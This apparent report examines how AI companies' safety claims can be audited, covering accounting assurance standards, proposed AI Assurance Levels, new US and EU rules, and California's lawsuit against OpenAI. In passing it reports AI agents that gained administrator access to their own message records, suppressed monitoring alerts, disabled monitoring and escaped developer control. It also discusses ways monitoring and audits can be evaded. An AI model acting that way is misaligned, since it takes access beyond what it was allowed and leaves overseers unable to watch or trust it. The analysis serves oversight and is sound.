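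The best argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that someone with an employee's access can open records nobody thought to offer and talk to enough staff to have a real chance of finding the one who knows about a problem. According to NDTV, METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would help with employees who don't want their managers to know what they said.

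Even embedded evaluators can review only the records a company keeps. In March 2026 METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% of use to closer to 100%. If monitoring covers a random tenth of sessions, an incident that happens in one session has a 90% chance of being missed. If it is missed, an evaluator who searches every monitoring log will find no trace of it.

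Records can also be unreliable when the AI being investigated had access to them. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the agents' message board, agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran the software holding the messages. This would have made it relatively easy to edit or delete them. The investigators found no sign that any agent had done so and thought it unlikely, but METR says they could not rule it out.

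## Formal audit and its degrees of assurance

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk three times while its opinion of the supporting evidence fell, and it had no rule for what verdict to give in that situation. Under accounting rules, an accountant who finds a company's figures plausible but cannot get enough evidence for them must give one of a few prescribed conclusions, so readers who know the terms can tell what went wrong.

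### What makes an examination an audit

Accountants examine many claims besides financial statements, such as a company's performance figures or its compliance with a law. The main international standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). A qualified practitioner could examine an AI company's safety claim under the same standard. Four features would distinguish the result from an ordinary outside review.

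An auditor measures a claim against criteria fixed in advance. Before accepting the work, the auditor must judge whether these criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and whether the report's users can see them. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would get reasonably consistent results with them. The invented claim that a model "could not" carry out a network intrusion without human help fails this test until someone defines what counts as an intrusion, what counts as help, and how many failed attempts add up to "could not."

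The auditor asks the company to state in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor then compares the company's statements with other evidence and considers whether the people making them were in a position to know. This check matters because a company can be wrong about its own work, as Anthropic was in its first answer about training pressure on the chain of thought. Auditors must also keep records that would let an experienced colleague with no connection to the job follow what they did and why.

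*An accountable signatory.* The signatory signs and dates the report and is solely responsible for its conclusion, even if an outside expert did much of the technical work. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Signatories in finance can also lose their licenses. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created after the Enron scandal, oversees the auditors of US public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit that could revoke the accreditation of AI auditors.

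*A conclusion in set terms.* Standard wording lets a reader distinguish "we checked and it is right" from "we saw nothing wrong."

Accountants call it an attestation engagement when an auditor examines a measurement the company made, for example by checking the logs of the company's ten intrusion attempts. In a direct engagement, the auditor makes the measurement, which here would mean running the attempts and reporting the result against the same criteria.

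### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two degrees of assurance.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the auditor misses a serious error | Acceptable, but higher | Acceptably low |
| Typical work | More questions to staff and comparisons of figures, fewer items checked | Examining the company's internal controls, testing them where the auditor relies on them, and seeking evidence from outside the company |
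| Typical conclusion | "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company has not complied | "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" |

An error is "material" if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the claim. In a limited-assurance report, the auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. This is weaker than it sounds, because an auditor who barely looked could truthfully state the same. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the auditor to summarize the work, usually at greater length than in a reasonable-assurance report, and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement.

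The risk in the table's first row is the share of false claims that pass in the earlier calculations. The IAASB gives no percentage for "acceptably low", so readers can't use an auditor's opinion directly in those calculations. They can only tell that auditors aim for a lower risk in reasonable assurance engagements than in limited assurance ones.

Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors see their task as more limited.

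### When a company withholds evidence

Outside testers and reviewers of AI models usually note what they didn't see and then give their conclusion anyway. When financial auditors can't get the evidence they need, they have to follow a procedure set out in the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*.

1. The auditor asks management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the directors and looks for another way to get the evidence.
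3. If no other way works, the auditor considers what the missing evidence could hide. If it could hide an error that is material but contained, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the statements "except for the possible effects" of the gap.
4. If it could hide an error that is material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws. An auditor who can't withdraw must disclaim an opinion, and the report then states only that the company engaged the auditor to do an audit.

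The same distinction between contained and pervasive problems applies when the auditor has the evidence and it reveals errors.

| | Material but contained | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

*ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (IAASA, 2026), the Irish audit regulator's version of the standard, defines "pervasive" effects as those that are not confined to particular items, could make up a substantial proportion of the financial statements, or are fundamental to users' understanding of them.

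Suppose the company behind the invented claim refuses to hand over the logs of its ten attempts. The auditor could rerun the test, and if the new runs supplied enough evidence, it would not need to qualify its opinion. If the company instead refused to list the versions of the model it operates, no amount of testing could replace the list. The gap would affect every statement about what "the released version" does and whether other versions matter, so the auditor would normally issue a disclaimer.

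An auditor must also decline an engagement if a restriction in the proposed terms looks certain to lead to a disclaimer, though a narrower engagement may still be possible. For example, METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. An accountant could have accepted those terms for a report on what the agents did, but not for one on whether OpenAI was safe.

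Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when an AI company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 as a precedent. That standard is milder, because missing evidence alone leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or withdrawal, and an adverse opinion requires evidence that the financial statements are wrong. A disclaimer is the more honest response to ignorance, but it hurts a company only if someone expects a clean opinion from it, as lenders and stock exchanges do. An AI company could leave a disclaimer unpublished unless a customer or regulator had asked for the audit, so the harsher rule may make sense until more customers and regulators ask for audits.

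### The four AI Assurance Levels

The categories of limited and reasonable assurance don't specify how much access and time an audit of an AI company needs. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to fill that gap. Their cost estimates come "with very high uncertainty."

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
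| Access | Several versions of the model through an API, with chain of thought and the option to turn off filters; company statements | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; full logs and training data; authority to examine anything | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections of sites |
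| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards | Rerunning a sample of company tests; extensive attacks; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; accounting for computing power | Checks on the hardware itself; several independent teams; attacks on the monitoring |
| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas sampled | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
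| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware supply | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
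| Readiness expected in January 2026 | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For example, they suggest that a company could count as "leading" if, within the past year, it had produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art.

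The levels describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how well the company performed. An AAL-3 audit might find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, so customers can't tell how a company did from an advertised "AAL-2 audit" unless they also read the auditor's conclusion.

AAL-2 also doesn't fit neatly between the accountants' two degrees of assurance. ISAE 3000 covers both intentional and unintentional misstatements, so an auditor who gives reasonable assurance must reduce the risk of missing either. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The AAL scale addresses mistakes at its lower end and deception at its upper end, so AAL-3 is the closer match for reasonable assurance.

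### What the auditor stops taking on trust

At AAL-1, the auditor can test the model but accepts most of what the company says about itself. For example, if the company says it ran ten attempts and describes how it scored them, the auditor relies on that account.

An AAL-2 auditor samples direct evidence, such as test logs, release checklists and records of decisions. The auditor also rebuilds some of the company's tests and compares the audited model with the deployed one, using statistical signatures of their outputs. Sampling can miss problems. Suppose a company runs 40 versions of its models and one lacks a critical filter. An auditor who examines eight versions at random has a 20% chance of picking that one. If the company left it off the list the auditor samples from, the chance is zero, however many versions the auditor examines.

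Under AAL-3, the auditor has continuous visibility instead of a sample, and uses compute accounting as the main tool for finding what is missing from the list. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so the auditor can compare the company's total computing power with the amount its records account for. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and its records account for 97% of them. The remaining 270,000 chip-days are enough for a hidden training run of 100,000 chip-days but not one of 400,000. The auditor can therefore rule out undisclosed runs only above a certain size. Removing a model's refusals by further training takes far less computing power than building the model, so it could easily go undetected.

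The calculation also assumes that the company has disclosed all its chips and that nobody has altered the records. At AAL-4, the auditor tests those assumptions too. Chips would produce cryptographic evidence of what they had run, inspectors would visit data centers at short notice and take some hardware apart to look for tampering, and staff could earn rewards for reporting undeclared computing power. Records can be open to alteration even when a company is honest, as when agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to their own message records in July. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from arms control and suggest using it to check, for example, an agreement between the US and China, in which each side would assume that the other might cheat.

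Whether the upper levels are worth their cost depends on how many false claims are deliberate. If 180 of the 200 false claims in the hypothetical set of 1,000 are honest mistakes and 20 are lies, an audit that catches 70% of the mistakes and none of the lies passes 74 false claims. If 95% of the true claims also pass, 8.9% of the passed claims are false. Catching 95% of the mistakes lowers the figure to 3.7%, but 20 of the 29 remaining false claims are lies, which better sampling can do little to catch. A reader who thinks AI companies hardly ever lie about safety should be content with a good AAL-2 audit, but one who expects more lies, or a few with catastrophic consequences, has reason to want AAL-3.

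### What has been piloted

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of this kind. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he mentioned plans for pilot audits but said the organization was not trying to be the auditor itself. He told Fortune that existing accounting, auditing and testing firms could take on the work, or that new companies could form to do it (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

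METR's two later reviews of Anthropic's reports, in March and May 2026, also resemble AAL-1. They relied heavily on the company's answers, though METR also drew on its own tests. In some respects, the investigation at OpenAI examined records more deeply than AAL-2 requires, but it was short and concerned a single incident.

METR's placement of embedded evaluators at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. The evaluators probably have more access than an AAL-2 audit needs, but less than AAL-3, under which the auditor may examine everything. Besides having access, an AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the audited model is the deployed one, and state a conclusion at a declared level of assurance. The mid-2026 date in the table was a forecast of what auditors could do if companies and funders invested in it, and is weak evidence of what they would agree to do.

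### Signing the example claim

The invented claim covers both the model's ability and the released version's refusals. The company based it on ten attempts, four of which crashed, with a limit of 10 million tokens each, and decided to treat a success rate above 20% as dangerous. At the start, an auditor knows only what the company states.

At AAL-1, a small team might spend three weeks running its own intrusion tests through the API, then try to get past the refusals. If the model failed the tests and the refusals held, the team could sign this:

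> We tested two versions of the model for three weeks, with its safeguards on and off. We relied on the company's written statement that its ten attempts ran as described. Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially wrong. We give limited assurance, and only for the two versions we tested.

Every sentence would be true even with the four crashes in the logs. The team was not careless, since an AAL-1 audit doesn't normally include reading the logs, and readers are warned of that in the second sentence.

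An AAL-2 auditor would read the logs and find the crashes. The company's claim would then rest on six attempts, and an accountant would ask it to correct the claim or accept a qualified opinion. The auditor would also notice that the company's evidence does not meet its own standard. Even ten clean failures would not rule out a success rate above 20%. It takes 14 to bring the 95% upper bound down to 19%. If the auditor ran them, the signed conclusion might read:

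> We read the logs of all ten reported attempts. Four were crashes, and the company has corrected its claim. We ran 14 further attempts on the same practice network, with 100 million tokens each, and the model failed all of them. In our opinion, its success rate on that network is below the 20% the company treats as dangerous. We confirmed that customers receive the version we tested, and that version refused the intrusion requests in our sample. We assumed that the logs are genuine. We did not examine other versions, or how much the model helps a human attacker.

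This conclusion is much better, and narrower. It omits the words "could not" because no criterion would support them. The auditor's opinion covers one network, and the company left three others out of its tests. An auditor with AAL-2 access should ask to see those results, and what the auditor could conclude would depend on them.

### Is AAL-1 an audit?

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits by some standards in other fields, such as the PCAOB's general standard for audits of financial statements, which calls for reasonable assurance. Accountants also give limited assurance on financial statements, but they call that work a review. Brundage and colleagues argue that AAL-1 still provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment and is a sensible starting point.

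The defense is right about the evidence, but it doesn't justify the word "audit." People who read that independent auditors examined a model will mostly think of financial audits, and a press release or headline is likely to drop the number after "AAL." That would recreate the expectations gap in a field where few readers know the terms. ISAE 3000 similarly discourages reports from saying that an examination was done "by reference to" the standard, because the phrase may mislead people about whether the auditor followed it. Supporters of AAL-1 would lose little by calling it a review, which would describe what METR did more accurately.

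### Auditing against a company's own policy

A more basic objection to audits at every level is that they need criteria, and Brundage and colleagues agree that no set for advanced AI systems is universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. Existing regulations contain few substantive standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published a standard called AEF-1, but it covers how evaluators should work and what they should disclose, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a model is safe. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who finds no suitable criteria must decline the engagement, and "vague descriptions of expectations" do not qualify.

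An auditor can check whether an AI company follows its published safety policies, but this works only for some commitments. In principle, the accounting rules let an auditor use criteria that the company developed for the purpose, as well as criteria from laws or expert bodies, provided the company's criteria don't make the resulting report misleading.

| Commitment | Could an auditor find a breach? |
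|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Yes, from the dates |
| Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Yes, from the distribution list |
| The invented company treats a success rate above 20% as dangerous | Yes, with enough attempts, once it has defined the task |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a model that could stand in for scarce, world-class expertise | Sometimes, but two competent auditors could disagree |
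| Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review | Hardly, since almost any step counts |
| OpenAI "may" review its safety determinations with its Safety Advisory Group | No, because a company can't breach a permission |

The commitments that bear most directly on catastrophe are the hardest to audit, and the easiest are mostly about paperwork. Commitments about danger can be precise, as the 20% threshold is. But a company that knows auditors will check its policy has a reason to write "may" instead of "will." It can also change a threshold when a new model approaches it, as a critic accused Anthropic of doing with its wording on novel weapons. An auditor could then correctly confirm compliance, and the public would not learn of the change unless the report mentioned it. Audit criteria are supposed to be neutral, which is hard to ensure when the company being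 audited can edit them.

Accounting rules allow an auditor to examine only the part of a subject for which suitable criteria exist, as long as the report makes clear that it does not cover the rest. An audit of an AI company's policy could therefore list the commitments the auditor found too vague to check. Companies would dislike the list, so it might do more to make their policies precise than a clean opinion on the remaining commitments would.

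Even if a company's policy is perfectly precise, an audit against it can establish only that the company did what it promised, not that the promise was adequate. A threshold of 20%, for example, may be far too high for a tool that criminals can run thousands of times. Somebody other than the company has to decide whether a threshold is acceptable, and until regulators or standards bodies do so, these audits will mainly show which companies keep their promises. That is still useful, since METR did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds when it tested Claude Opus 5.5.

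### Certifying the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, provides agreed criteria for one kind of formal audit, which examines the system an organization uses to manage its work with AI. To conform, the organization needs an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and the effects of its systems on people, internal audits, management reviews, and a process for correcting faults. It also works through a list of controls and explains which ones it applies. Separate certification bodies, not ISO itself, examine companies against the standard, typically issue a certificate for three years, and carry out shorter checks each year.

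Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 meets most of the conditions for an audit. The criteria are public and the company didn't write them, and an outside body gathers evidence and issues the result under its own name. Because there are no criteria for model safety, certification examines the organization's procedures, for which criteria exist. The standard sets no limit on a model's hacking ability and no minimum refusal rate, and it requires no test of either.

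A certified company could therefore have published the invented claim, even with the four crashes. The certifier might ask whether the company has a procedure for checking test results and look at some records of its use, which could uncover the crashes if the certifier happened to sample that test. But the certifier would not assess whether 10 million tokens were enough, because the audit covers only the management system. The certificate also would not show whether the model's risks are acceptable, since the company sets its own risk criteria under the standard. This is a milder form of the problem with company policies.

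A certificate may cover only one product or business unit, and a logo on the company's website doesn't show that scope. Accountants working under ISAE 3000 may report through a symbol only if a written report is readily available alongside it. A customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 logo could reasonably ask for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the company left out.

Certification still makes a company's own claims somewhat more believable, because a company with assigned responsibilities and a working process for correcting faults is more likely to notice, for example, that its practice network keeps crashing. However, the certificate does not assess any particular result.

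## Audits required by law or agreement

Without a legal requirement, an AI company can turn away a certifier, refuse to show a reviewer its logs, or let an evaluator's contract lapse. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Other recent rules use similar wording but require less. The table compares the main rules that apply to AI developers.

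| Rule | Who must accept an outside check | What the outsider examines | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result | Closest kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | The public sees the company's own account | The state can act against a company that breaks the law | Self-report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | Compliance with the act and with the company's own policy | The public and state officials, with redactions | Possible civil penalties for the violations | An audit with no stated degree of assurance |
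| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law, if a company hires an auditor | The company that hired the auditor | No set consequence | Depends on the contract |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it, for their riskiest models | The model | The European Commission | The Commission can investigate, order changes and impose fines | Outside testing |
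| White House accord | Its six signatories | Whether controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem | Outside review |

### Laws that stop at disclosure

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," their own policy on catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes the same general approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both as laws that make developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Neither state requires an outsider to check the result.

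These laws still make a self-report more believable. In California, a company that ignores its published framework is breaking the law. But officials need evidence to prove a violation, and the company wrote most of the documents they would start from.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) borrows much of its structure from the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and adds an audit requirement. Companies must hire an independent auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company with less revenue could train an equally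 dangerous model without being audited, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

The auditor checks compliance with the part of the act that governs company frameworks. A company must follow its framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly answers the objection that a company could quietly loosen a threshold before its audit, because the company could still loosen it but would have to disclose and justify the change.

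The same part of the act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit could cover a safety claim directly. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose the company behind the invented claim offered it as evidence that its model poses no catastrophic risk, and the auditor found that four of the ten intrusion attempts had crashed. An auditor who thought the staff had made an understandable mistake could report that the company substantially complied with the act even though its claim was wrong. An accountant examining the claim itself would want it corrected even if the mistake was honest.

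The act's definition of catastrophic risk has the same gap as the invented claim. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has evaded its developer's or user's control. An auditor could therefore confirm full compliance without checking how much the model helps a human hacker.

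SB 315 also doesn't require the auditor to test a model. It calls for an audit "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," which sounds like the rules American accountants follow to give reasonable assurance on financial statements. But those rules have no criteria for catastrophic risk, and the act doesn't specify a level of assurance. The auditor has to describe whether the company "substantially complied," list material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. For precise promises, such as publication dates, a demanding auditor could reach reasonable assurance. A less demanding one might read some policies, interview a few managers and issue a report with the same title. To tell how thorough an audit was, readers will have to check the methods section, which every report must include.

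The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes away would have to persuade the company to store the records that accounting rules require, or acknowledge that those records don't exist.

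The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company may remove trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it normally has to describe what it removed and why. It may make the same redactions if officials ask for the report, so the people who enforce the act may start with little more information than the public has.

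A company faces no penalty for a bad report itself, but the attorney general can sue it over what the report reveals, such as a failure to follow its framework, or for never hiring an auditor. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a first fine could cost less than an AAL-2 audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a large company from skipping the audit, but the penalties give it little reason to pay for a thorough one.

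### Regulating auditors in California

On September 9, 2026, California's governor approved two laws about AI auditors. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for "independent verification organizations," or IVOs, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending IVOs, taking into account misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

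SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any AI company. An organization can hold the designation without auditing anyone's compliance with state law. The law does give developers a modest reason to hire an IVO, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

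The companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must give the audited company a signed and dated statement that they followed the law's rules, and the agency can remove them from the registry for violations. SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a registered auditor could complete one without testing for dangerous abilities.

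Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't create a body to certify it. Audits under the law begin a year before California's registry has to open, so companies will mostly judge the competence of the first auditors themselves.

Two other states have taken smaller steps, with Virginia ordering a study of how to license auditors and Connecticut authorizing a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom has spent two years developing the independent verification organization (IVO) model and wants these organizations to examine AI systems with their own tools. It compares this to an independent crash test, as opposed to "an audit of a company's paperwork."

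Fathom sees its approach in the Great American AI Act, a nonbinding discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for comment in June 2026. Under the draft, CAISI would set safety standards and license IVOs to oversee advanced models. If an IVO found that a model broke the standards or posed an imminent threat, it would notify the attorneys general of the US and participating states, who could ask a court to intervene. Unlike the Illinois act, the draft would require outsiders to examine the models and would not leave the criteria to the companies.

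### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

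1. Internal controls monitor models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended."
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

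The arrangement is close to the Three Lines Model, with an outsider added. It is weak as an audit because the criterion is "operating as intended," and the company decides what it intends. If a company intends to monitor only one in ten of its agents' sessions and does so, the assessor can truthfully report that monitoring operates as intended. An accountant might decline the work because the criterion is unsuitable.

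"Auditor or evaluator" is also loose enough to include work that doesn't end in an opinion. OpenAI counts its November agreements with outside evaluators toward the accord, but ITPro mentions no plan for any of the four evaluators to give an overall verdict on OpenAI's controls. The accord's four layers include no promise to publish the outsider's findings, so unless the company chooses to release them, the accord gives assurance mainly to the company's own directors.

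Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules about assessors, but the definitions are indeed absent from the accord's text. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method.

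Desai's commercial interest matters more when she proposes remedies. She recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Depending on who wrote them, those requirements could favor established assurance firms over groups like METR, which have more experience with how advanced models misbehave. She acknowledges part of this problem, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

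### Outside evaluators and the Commission's powers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to let qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to testing the models themselves.

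The two main exceptions let a company skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the company is the first to judge whether they apply. If it underestimates the new model's risks, it may conclude that the model is similar to the old one and needs no outside test.

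The evaluators test the model but don't give an opinion on whether the company followed the code. The company reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. In accounting terms, this is a self-report that includes outside testing.

Cooley groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York disclosure laws. That is fair as a description of the companies' duties, but the Commission's powers go further. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Unlike a financial auditor, it can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

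### Lessons from two existing audit laws

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows the risk of leaving an audit law's coverage unclear. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

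Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and the notices that the law requires for candidates from 13. The true compliance rate could be much higher, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or doesn't use a tool the law covers.

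The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Illinois should have less trouble identifying the companies its law covers. Few developers meet the law's thresholds, and from 2027 those that do must file disclosure statements with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Like the New York law, though, the Illinois law sets no safety standard that an audited system must meet.

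The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what an accountant would call an audit. Under Article 37, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the act. The Commission's rules for these audits call for reasonable assurance. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one, and must explain any part of the audit it couldn't complete. The platform then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must publish this report and the audit report, but can remove confidential material.

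Illinois has no such duty to reply. Its auditors must recommend improvements where they find material deviations, but a company can publish the recommendations and ignore them. The European audits still share one difficulty with AI audits, because some of the platforms' most important duties concern "systemic risks," such as harm to public debate, and competent auditors could disagree about how much a platform must do to reduce them.

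### Evidence from investigations and lawsuits

An attorney general can investigate a company that never agreed to an audit. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public disclosures would have covered no more than a third of the incidents.

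The figures may not be comparable. OpenAI might have given investigators a broader list that included minor episodes, or it might still have been reviewing some cases when it published. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state had subpoenaed the company on September 30, but the press reports don't establish whether OpenAI gave the number in response or volunteered it.

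Even so, the case shows how an investigation can address omissions, which are the hardest problem for outside testers and reviewers. Investigators can demand every record of a certain kind, including ones the company never offered to a reviewer, and ask a court to enforce the demand. If the case goes to trial, lawyers can question staff under oath. An embedded evaluator may see the same records sooner but cannot force a company to produce them.

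Companies might not have had to report most of these cases under SB 315. The law requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can also count if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. No published account of the Hugging Face attack describes an injury.

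California is also challenging OpenAI's safety claims without relying on a law about AI audits. It is using its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive. The court might have to hear evidence from both sides and decide whether particular safety claims misled the public.

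OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the attorney general is trying to win a case, so the complaint is weaker evidence than an auditor's opinion would be.

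The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state's requests that OpenAI surrender profits and change its practices could matter much more.

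A lawsuit is a slow way to check a claim. California filed its complaint four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved by then. The state still depends on the company's records. Bonta alleges that the extent of the violations remains unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations," and he cites the company's report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

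## How much access an assessor needs

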